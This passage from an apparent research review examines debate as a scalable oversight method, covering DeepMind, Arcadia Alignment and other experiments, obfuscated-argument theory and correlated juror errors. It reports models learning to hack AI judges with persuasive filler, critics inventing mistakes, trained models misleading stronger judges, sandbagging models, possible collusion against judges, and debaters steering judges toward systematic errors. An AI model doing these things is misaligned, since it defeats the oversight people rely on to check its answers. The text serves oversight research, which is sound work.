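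If judges mostly copy the critic, the gain in the successful pairings is what we would expect from replacing a weak grader with a stronger one. In those pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic's macro-F1. Such a gain is useful when a developer already trusts the critic, but scalable oversight is needed when the developer can't assume the critic is trustworthy. The critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer and had no incentive to mislead the judge. A commenter under the June update objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The commenter was almost certainly Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 study with experienced human debaters. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format wasn't adversarial and said they hoped to train models on both kinds of debate.

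### How well the conditions fit earlier results

The May paper doesn't claim to reconcile the earlier findings. It says the conditions don't cleanly match debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer, but a rough comparison is still useful.

The conditions fit the hidden-text results well. A debater who has read the story can judge the answers much better than somebody who hasn't, and verified quotations give the judge evidence to use. This could explain why debate helped in Khan and colleagues' study. In Parrish and colleagues' study, the writers also knew the stories, but the readers had little time to check the arguments. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself with nothing hidden, the debaters had no advantage over the judge. Gemma 7B may have been unable to follow the arguments, and the same could be true of the small Gemma model that became less accurate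 in Carro and colleagues' study.

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges are harder to explain. Both were weaker than the debaters, yet neither gained much from debate when no information was hidden from them. Perhaps they didn't check the arguments, but nobody measured this. The same explanation could also account for almost any failure after the fact. Researchers should measure both conditions on new pairings before running the debates to see whether they predict the results.

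The debate format may matter as much as the models. In the 2024 debates, the same model argued for both answers, so the judge never learned which answer the model would have chosen. In the 2026 debates, the critic gave its own assessment, and a judge could improve by adopting it. The recent gains therefore don't show that the older format would work with better models. Running both formats with the same models and questions could test this.

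Faulty answer keys may account for some negative results. In an earlier experiment by Elasky's team on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, after debate judges accepted 90% of the solutions that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced the increase to errors in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions defined a date range as including both its first and last day, but the test for a ten-day range required a list of nine dates. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked them wrong. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. These errors are a good reason to discount the experiment, and they led the team to use different benchmarks in later ones.

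### Letting the two sides agree

Most of these debates let the two sides argue largely as they like. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the two models to settle their disagreement instead of competing.

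The researchers had pairs of strong models answer very difficult multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which exactly one model was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific premise or step they disagreed on, which the paper calls the crux. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the discussion ended when they agreed. A weaker model then read the transcript and chose an answer.

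| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

When the study compared judges of different strengths, the cooperative format beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict in a debate, while weak judges find an agreed answer easier to use. This comparison used only one pair of debaters, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

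The judge had little effect on the result in the cooperative format. Both pairs of models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mostly measures how often two strong models reach the right answer through discussion. Always taking the better model's answer in each pair would have given 64.6%.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, an assumption debate was meant to work without. They say neither format protects the judge if a model is fundamentally dishonest. So the cooperative format may be a good way to combine the knowledge of models a developer trusts, but the experiment provides little evidence about supervising models the developer doesn't trust.

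### How the baseline changes the result

Judges were right 49.2% of the time with debate and 19.6% of the time alone, but the debaters' arguments may have contributed nothing to this gain of almost 30 points. The researchers had selected questions on which one of the two debaters was right, so a judge who picked one of their answers at random would have scored 50%. Narrowing the choice to two answers could therefore account for the entire improvement.

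A weak baseline had a different cause in the study by Elasky and colleagues. They rejudged the larger Qwen debaters' coding transcripts with a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both.

| Judge | Judge's prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
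| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points, not significant |

The scores after debate hardly changed, and the gain shrank because judges got better at evaluating an undisputed solution. A smaller gain with the stronger judge fits the proposed conditions, since that judge was the same model as the critic. The effect of the prompt is more worrying, because rewording it halved the gain without changing either model. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check, and this seems to have led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions. But the simpler wording lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

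On mathematics, judges did worse with consultancy than when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues found that hearing the proposer's defence led judges to agree with wrong answers more often. For the larger Qwen models, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but the solution alone by only 4.9. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did 0.4 points worse than the solution alone, and the smaller Qwen judge did five points worse with debate than with the solution alone. In these cases, much of debate's apparent benefit was protection from one-sided persuasion, which a developer could also avoid by not asking the model to defend itself. The evidence for debate is stronger on logic puzzles and, for the larger Qwen models, on code, where debate beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points under the original prompts.

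F1 can also favour one format. Michael pointed out that a judge can score higher on it by dividing its verdicts more evenly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen models on code and found that the effect explained only about one of the 14 points. Accuracy also improved by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three original successes. On mathematics, the larger Qwen judge's accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

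*NYU Debate Training Update* reported preliminary results in which judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, as supporters of debate would hope. Accuracy also rose with skill in baselines that lacked debate's distinctive features, so the improvement may not be due to debate itself.

Researchers could also make open consultancy a harder test. A commenter on a forum post about Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study proposed training the consultant to be as convincing as possible, with a slight preference for bad answers. The consultant's honesty would then have to come from the oversight method rather than the model's earlier training.

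## Experiments that train models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but in most of the debates described so far, nobody had trained the debaters to win. In training, one model plays both sides many thousands of times and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that persuaded the judge, including any that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A judge's accuracy with untrained models is a poor guide to its accuracy once models are trained to earn high scores from it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught small AI judges to imitate a larger model's scores for chat responses. Some judges reasoned in writing before scoring and others didn't, and the two kinds performed fairly similarly on a fixed test. The researchers then used the judges' scores to train other models. Models trained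 with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher scores from those judges, while the larger model's scores for the same responses began to fall. Models trained with the reasoning judges also earned high scores from the larger model, but only because they had learned a misleading way of answering that fooled other AI judges too. The study didn't involve debate, but a debate judge tested only on prompted debaters could fail in the same way.

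### Early attempts with hidden text

In a debate update from autumn 2023, Anthropic described training versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. For each question, the model wrote a statement for each of the two answers, without seeing the other statement. The statement the judge preferred earned a reward, and the other earned an equal penalty. At the same time, the researchers trained the judge on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

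These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the gain came from a better judge, not better arguments. Debaters that won more often didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. The plan was to train the judge on questions with known answers, freeze it, and test whether it could judge debates about a new task, but the update stopped before that stage.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They had first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debates. The debater was a much smaller model, Llama3-8B. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 questions about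 stories the judge couldn't read, its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultant may have learned to exploit one judge's quirks, which would have helped less against an opponent with a better-supported case.

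However, the debaters' rebuttals seem to have contributed little. When the judge read two independent arguments, one for each answer, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a debate. It was no less accurate after single-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal. The judge was also a larger model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. And because the experiment assigned each debater its answer, it couldn't test whether debate training achieves its main purpose, which is to make a model's own answers more accurate.

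### Google DeepMind's training game

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that tested this directly. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The model plays two roles, a generator that solves problems and a critic that looks for mistakes. Each round has three steps:

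1. The generator thinks in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, thinks in private, and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads everything except the private thinking and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.

The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Both roles share one set of weights, which training updates, while the judge stays fixed. The critic's word limit is 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run, and it loses reward in proportion to any excess.

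Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the baseline, the generator is the only player, so the judge reads its solution without a critique. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF. In the other comparison, the generator gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, which gives an approximate ceiling on performance.

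After debate training, a developer would discard the critic and keep only the generator's first response. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about the study that they therefore mostly don't care what the critic does, as long as the generator's solutions become correct and well aligned. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that it may sometimes lie.

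### One result, two percentages

The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on held-out problems. The last two columns convert these accuracies to PGR, each using a different floor. Kenton and colleagues report the values in the first column. The floor for the second is the judge's accuracy when it solves the held-out problems itself, 66.70%.

| Reward came from | Peak accuracy | PGR above the baseline | PGR above the judge's own accuracy |
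|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.63% | 0% | 56% |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.74% | 45% | 76% |
| The answer key | 77.30% | 100% | 100% |

For debate, the reported figure is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

and the alternative is

(74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 8.04 / 10.60 ≈ 76%.

The first calculation is the right one for a developer deciding whether to add a critic to existing training. The second uses the supervisor's own performance as its floor, as Burns and colleagues did in 2023, so it's better for comparing debate with weak-to-strong training. It makes debate look better, but it also shows that the model had already closed more than half the gap without a critic. On this scale, debate adds only about 20 percentage points.

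Both percentages depend on a ceiling from a single training run. If a better run had reached 79%, the reported PGR would have fallen from 45% to 33%. The difference between debate and the baseline is better supported because it is based on three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The four debate runs used different word limits or prompts and behaved similarly, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on one favorable setting.

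### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

The researchers needed the correct answers to find each peak. A developer who trains a model on open-ended research, for example, doesn't have them and can't tell when accuracy has started to fall. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider what happened after the peak more important than its height.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge also became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

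MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 73 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct ones and 8 of the 27 wrong ones has an MCC of about 0.59. If the generator learns to be more persuasive, the judge might accept 70 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones. The average reward then rises from 0.73 to 0.90 although the solutions are no better, and the MCC falls to about 0.32.

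In the baseline runs, almost every solution contained text that served to sway the judge rather than solve the problem by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In runs with a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

The critic may not account for all of the improvement. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. The generator was therefore under less optimization pressure at each step than in the baseline, which could delay judge hacking even if the critiques were useless. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, however. A baseline that learned equally slowly would show how much of the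 stability comes from the critic.

Another experiment suggests that judge hacking spreads easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did well on those problems but noticeably worse on new ones, while the baseline model's reward dropped less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to mislead could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

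They also tried two methods without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The generator learned to exploit this judge even faster than in the baseline. In the other, the generator had to split its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check one at a time. This resembles Ought's approach to evaluating arguments, although here a single judge read all the steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

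### Why the critic needed limits

When a critic is added, both players have an incentive to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues.

Two features of the game favour the critic. It reads the solution before it writes, so it can adapt its attack, while the generator has to prepare for any attack. It also gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The researchers had instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A different prompt, asking for the strongest case against every solution, led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instruction.

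Because of this, Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Their word limits were enough to keep accuracy stable, but even the restricted critic relied partly on emphatic language and trivial objections. The critic may also be unable to explain a subtle flaw in 150 words, and on harder tasks the flaws that matter most may take the longest to explain.

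A stronger judge might allow longer critiques, but a developer won't always have one, so the researchers also tested a weaker judge by barring it from reasoning in writing. This judge became unreliable fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the generator could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the model was nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and no reply. This is some evidence that longer debates can make up for a weaker judge, which is what scalable oversight needs. The transcripts are less reassuring, because the critic often invented mistakes and the generator responded with more forceful persuasion.

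Another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, explains part of the difficulty. They gave the critic correct labels for a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned to classify the solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. So a critic may fail to convey correct classifications to the judge even if it meets the condition in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that it classify solutions better than the judge does.

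The task may have made this harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. Finding an error therefore wasn't enough to settle the verdict. The judge or the critic might have to solve the problem from the start, which debate is supposed to spare the judge from doing.

A panel of different judges is another possible defence, since an argument that misleads one judge may not mislead the rest. Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and of AI models, but the debaters hadn't trained against any of them.

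### When answers improve and the judge gets worse

The 2026 experiment by Wells and co-workers, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also used a weaker AI judge and mathematics problems. As the model's solutions became more accurate, the critic learned to win with harsh objections with little substance, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

A model can learn from a judge that is becoming less reliable, probably because training depends on differences in reward. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, similarly argues that the judge in debate training has to be informative on average but doesn't have to become more accurate.

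It also matters whether the judge errs in favor of the generator or the critic. A generator that exploits the judge earns high rewards for wrong solutions and learns to produce more of them. If the critic exploits the judge instead, correct and incorrect solutions both lose, which weakens the training signal but doesn't necessarily reward wrong solutions over correct ones. When the critic wins almost every time, as it did in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits, the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions hardly differ, so the model has little to learn from. The model in the Wells experiment may have kept improving because its critic wasn't yet winning that often. The published curves from that experiment come from a single random seed, so the improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

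### Does the critic have to learn?

In both of these experiments, the critic learned alongside the generator. In 2026, Gould and co-workers at Arcadia Alignment asked whether it needs to. Instead of training models, they generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique, then selected among them. Choosing the best of many samples shifts a model's output in roughly the same direction as training, and researchers can vary the selection pressure on each player separately. The method is expensive, at about $500 per problem, and the main tests covered only 28 problems in programming, visual logic and formal proofs.

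To select a solution, a judge scores each combination of solution and critique with its estimated probability that the solution is correct. Suppose solution A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 against three critiques, and solution B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. If the critic is unoptimized, its critiques count equally, and A wins with an average of 0.60 against 0.57. If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, B wins because its lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0.1. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the critique that lowered A's score to 0.1 found a real error or only sounded convincing.

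Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the programming answers worse, so judge hacking can occur without any training. The same selection raised accuracy on visual logic by about 20 points. Adding an unoptimized critic reversed the damage on programming and helped with the proofs. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought further gains on programming and logic but made the proofs less accurate. Giving the solver an equally large thinking budget helped less on programming and logic, so the extra text doesn't explain the gains there.

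Optimizing the critic made no detectable difference overall. Arcadia Alignment calls this inconclusive, because the estimates become noisier as more weight falls on a few extreme critiques. Results on the ten individual programming problems help explain the average. On five, the optimized critic did better because it could work out a concrete input that made the program fail. On one, it couldn't find such an input, and stronger optimization made the result worse. In a follow-up comment on the study, a contributor reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a reply.

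### Why the three experiments disagree

Google DeepMind's preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn along with the generator. Arcadia Alignment's result suggests the opposite. The table lists the main differences among the three experiments.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and co-workers | Arcadia Alignment |
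|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
| Starting accuracy | Just under two thirds | High, on an easier set of problems | Mostly under 60%, by selection |
| Main restriction | Critiques of 50 to 150 words | Short private reasoning | No private reasoning |
| Effect on answers | Better than the baseline | Improved during training | Better with a critic |
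| Effect on the judge | Stayed reliable for longer | Became less reliable | Less hacking on programming and proofs |
| Effect of a learning or optimized critic | Needed for the gain | Exploited the judge | None detected |

Training, unlike selection, can teach a model a trick on one problem that it then uses on the next, and Google DeepMind's experiment with fewer problems suggests that this happens easily. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together act as one fixed grader, which a generator could learn to exploit over thousands of problems. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may not optimize strongly enough to exploit the grader. That would explain why the two findings differ, but Arcadia Alignment also used different models and tasks, and it hasn't yet compared its method with full training runs.

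The difference between the Google DeepMind and Wells results may have more to do with how hard the problems were. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Wells model had already largely mastered its problems, and the researchers shortened its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to find, so its best strategy is to mislead the judge. In Google DeepMind's experiment, at least a quarter of the solutions were usually wrong, so an honest critic could still earn some reward. The stronger model may also have been better at finding those errors.

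Word limits probably mattered as well. Google DeepMind's unrestricted critic also dominated the judge, which matches the other team's result. Separating the effect of word limits from that of problem difficulty would require training the same models on easy and hard problems, with and without word limits.

The choice of measure accounts for some of the apparent conflict. Both teams report more accurate answers, but only Google DeepMind reports that the judge remains reliable. The judge's reliability matters even to a developer who will discard the critic and cares only about the answers. Without an answer key, the developer can't check the answers, and a judge that is getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones is a warning that the answers may soon get worse too.

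### Judges, models and tasks nobody has tried

None of the experiments described here used human judges during training. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, with an AI judge that had learned from human verdicts. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate, but their debaters were prompted models that had never been rewarded for persuading anyone. It is unknown whether debate would still improve people's accuracy if the debaters had learned from many human verdicts.

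Using human judges throughout would also be impractical because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (pieces of text), too many for anyone to judge quickly enough. They expect AI to do the judging while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, using an AI judge from the previous generation is a realistic test and not just a convenient substitute for using a human one. But their judge and generator had similar designs and training, and the gap between people and a superhuman system could produce different failures.

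The evidence on misaligned models is also limited. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers. With or without a critic, training brought the model back to about its usual accuracy despite the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Debate kept the judge more reliable in this experiment too. However, a model that gives wrong answers because of a prompt has no lasting tendency to do so, and the researchers call this a fairly mild test. In a first small study, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that models trained to perform badly on purpose recovered more slowly with weaker judges and longer debates.

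Models that are already misaligned could also cooperate against the judge. Even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Kenton and colleagues plan to start with models that don't yet collude and use training to keep them from starting. Their experiments didn't test whether this training works on a model that has already learned to collude.

The largest gap in these experiments is tasks without checkable answers. In mathematics, a critic can point to a specific error, such as a wrong calculation, and the judge can check it. A critic of a research plan or a piece of writing can point to fewer errors of this kind, so the judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive but empty objection from a good one. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models on such tasks and replacing the answer key with a more powerful AI judge that is kept out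 of the training.

In the Meta and Yale study by Liu and colleagues, some models learned to mislead a more powerful judge that had taken no direct part in their training. The small judges used in training had learned from the powerful judge's scores, which may have made the deception carry over more easily, but it also worked on GPT-4.1, whose scores they had not learned from. Experimenters who use a stronger AI judge as the answer key would therefore still need human experts to check a sample of the outputs.

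## Theoretical results and trends across capability gaps

Researchers revised the theory behind debate after an experiment at OpenAI failed. In it, people debated difficult physics questions in front of judges who knew less than they did. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, reported that a dishonest debater could present an argument too large for anyone to check. The honest debater could tell that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step, and the dishonest debater might not know where it was either.

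Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, and each step looks 99% likely to be correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument is probably flawed. But the honest debater has to point to a particular step, and whichever one it picks, the judge will most likely find nothing wrong and the dishonest debater will win.

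The honest debater could object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can raise the same objection against a long argument that is correct. The judge must then either reject every long argument or accept the flawed ones too. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues put the burden of proof on the solver. They told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, since the solver might cite results that don't exist. This rule is reasonable for competition problems, which have fairly short solutions, but it would lead the judge to reject many correct answers to research questions.

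Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate lets a judge who can do only quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that takes an astronomical amount of time. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge has only one small step to check. However, the proof assumes perfect debaters, who always know which step is false. The debaters at OpenAI didn't always know this, and a real AI system won't either if the question is hard enough.

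### Two protocols for debaters with limited computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from a procedure that would answer the question correctly if people had time to follow it. The procedure has many small steps, some of which require a human judgment. One AI system carries it out and records the intermediate results. A second system does the same and points to a step where the results differ, and a person checks that step.

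The paper proves that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. It also covers procedures that involve chance, which matters because people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

Obfuscated arguments don't work here, because the honest debater never has to search through an argument its opponent chose. Both sides follow the same procedure, so the honest side can compare results line by line. But this requires a procedure that someone has supplied and that the AI system can carry out in full. A model that has learned from millions of examples to judge a research plan unsafe may not be able to reach that conclusion through steps a person could check.

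Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, dropped the requirement for a procedure that the honest side can run in full. One player, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. The other, the estimator, says how likely the prover's statements are to be true. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
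3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and this becomes the new claim.
4. The players repeat these steps until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to check.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being correct without finding the flaw, and work out that the whole argument is only about 37% likely to hold. The prover gains by showing that a probability is wrong, but if it doesn't know where the flaw is, it can't tell which of the 100 estimates to challenge, so the argument's length no longer helps it. If the estimator's probabilities are accurate, a dishonest prover loses on average.

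The same estimator would also give 37% to a *correct* argument with 100 uncertain steps. When every step in a long argument matters, small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the conclusion a lot. The theorem therefore protects an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that such changes have little effect on the conclusion.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and go by the majority. With three independent pieces that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three come from the same mistaken source, the majority is right only 90% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines this weakness. Its author doesn't work on debate, had not had the analysis checked by anyone who does, and credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues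 with raising the problem. They acknowledge that the protocol can't verify that the evidence is independent and list this as an open problem.

### Which assumptions experiments have tested

The theorems show that honesty is a winning strategy under certain conditions. The table lists the most important ones and the closest experimental evidence.

| Assumption | Protocol | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
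| Judges answer the simplest questions correctly, apart from random slips | Both | Slanted arguments shift people's verdicts, and AI judges make mistakes that models learn to exploit |
| The question splits into pieces that a judge can check | Both | Ought's judges overlooked evidence that was missing or scattered |
| The honest side can carry out the whole procedure | Doubly-efficient debate | No direct test among these experiments |
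| The argument is stable and its evidence independent | Prover-estimator debate | One small study found that subclaims drifted off the subject |
| Training brings both players close to their best strategies | Both | Google DeepMind's critic kept attacking correct solutions, and the small study's prover barely changed |

The evidence on judges and on splitting questions is the most extensive, but it comes from simpler protocols than those in the theorems. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that this argument also depends on exploration. A model has to come across good arguments during training before the reward can reinforce them.

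### Training small models as prover and estimator

In the AAAI symposium paper *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train language models on the prover-estimator protocol. They used questions about the long stories in QuALITY, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, and both could read the story. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the person who checks the final claim. The researchers took the majority of several verdicts on each final claim.

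The estimator learned after every batch of debates. Its penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. Reinforcement learning updated the prover after every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct final answers.

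Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Its outputs stayed close to the original model's, so Guan and Hou think an untrained prover would have behaved about the same. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims weren't properly related to the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

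Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory don't automatically produce behaviour that a model can learn. They also describe the failures as structural rather than a result of the models' size, but their evidence doesn't support this. Training with the smallest model ran for at most 100 rounds, so the prover had only about 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the paper's limitations.

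According to the abstract, the players also settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything. In Google DeepMind's runs, by contrast, both players learned quickly and judge hacking followed. Results from small models that can't yet play the game aren't evidence of what capable players would do.

The study also didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Guan and Hou didn't build any debates with deliberately hidden flaws, and they report no results for the two baselines they describe, direct answering and ordinary debate. They say their results don't refute the protocol. But the study gives some reason to doubt that the protocol will work without careful preparation, since the estimator didn't become accurate even when it received stronger models' judgments about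 which claims were true.

### Judges who make the same mistake

The theorems can tolerate random human error but are less robust to systematic error, where people tend to be wrong in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies this as a weak point of debate and discusses changes that might partly fix it, such as changing when the protocol consults a person.

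In a Cambridge seminar, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) sketched how debaters could exploit such errors. In a debate that moves from claims to subclaims, the debaters influence which question the judge finally has to answer. Suppose people are right on 95% of the possible final questions. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the other 5%, their average accuracy offers no protection. Voudouris has since published a paper on the problem with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata.

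An experiment with randomly chosen questions therefore can't establish that a judge is safe to use. Carro and colleagues accept this limit on their own results, because their debaters defended fixed statements and couldn't look for topics people tend to get wrong. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer, since the researchers had selected arguments that swayed AI judges. Of the 196 participants who explained their verdicts in a slanted debate, 121 (62%) chose the slanted side. None of the main types of reason they gave, including physical evidence, was associated with resistance to the slant.

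Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. A jury may not help if its members all make the same mistakes. The table shows how often a majority would be right if the jurors made their mistakes independently.

| Chance that each juror is right | One juror | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 29% |

The second row represents a question on which most people share a misconception, so a larger jury makes the verdict worse. A debater that can choose the question will prefer this kind, which means adding jurors could help the dishonest side.

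AI jurors also often fail together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among copies of the same model on LLMBar, a test for AI judges. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the jurors always fail on the same questions. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for copies of a Qwen3 model and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. By a standard formula from survey statistics, seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as 1.04 independent jurors, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much as 1.35. Errors were still correlated when juries mixed model families.

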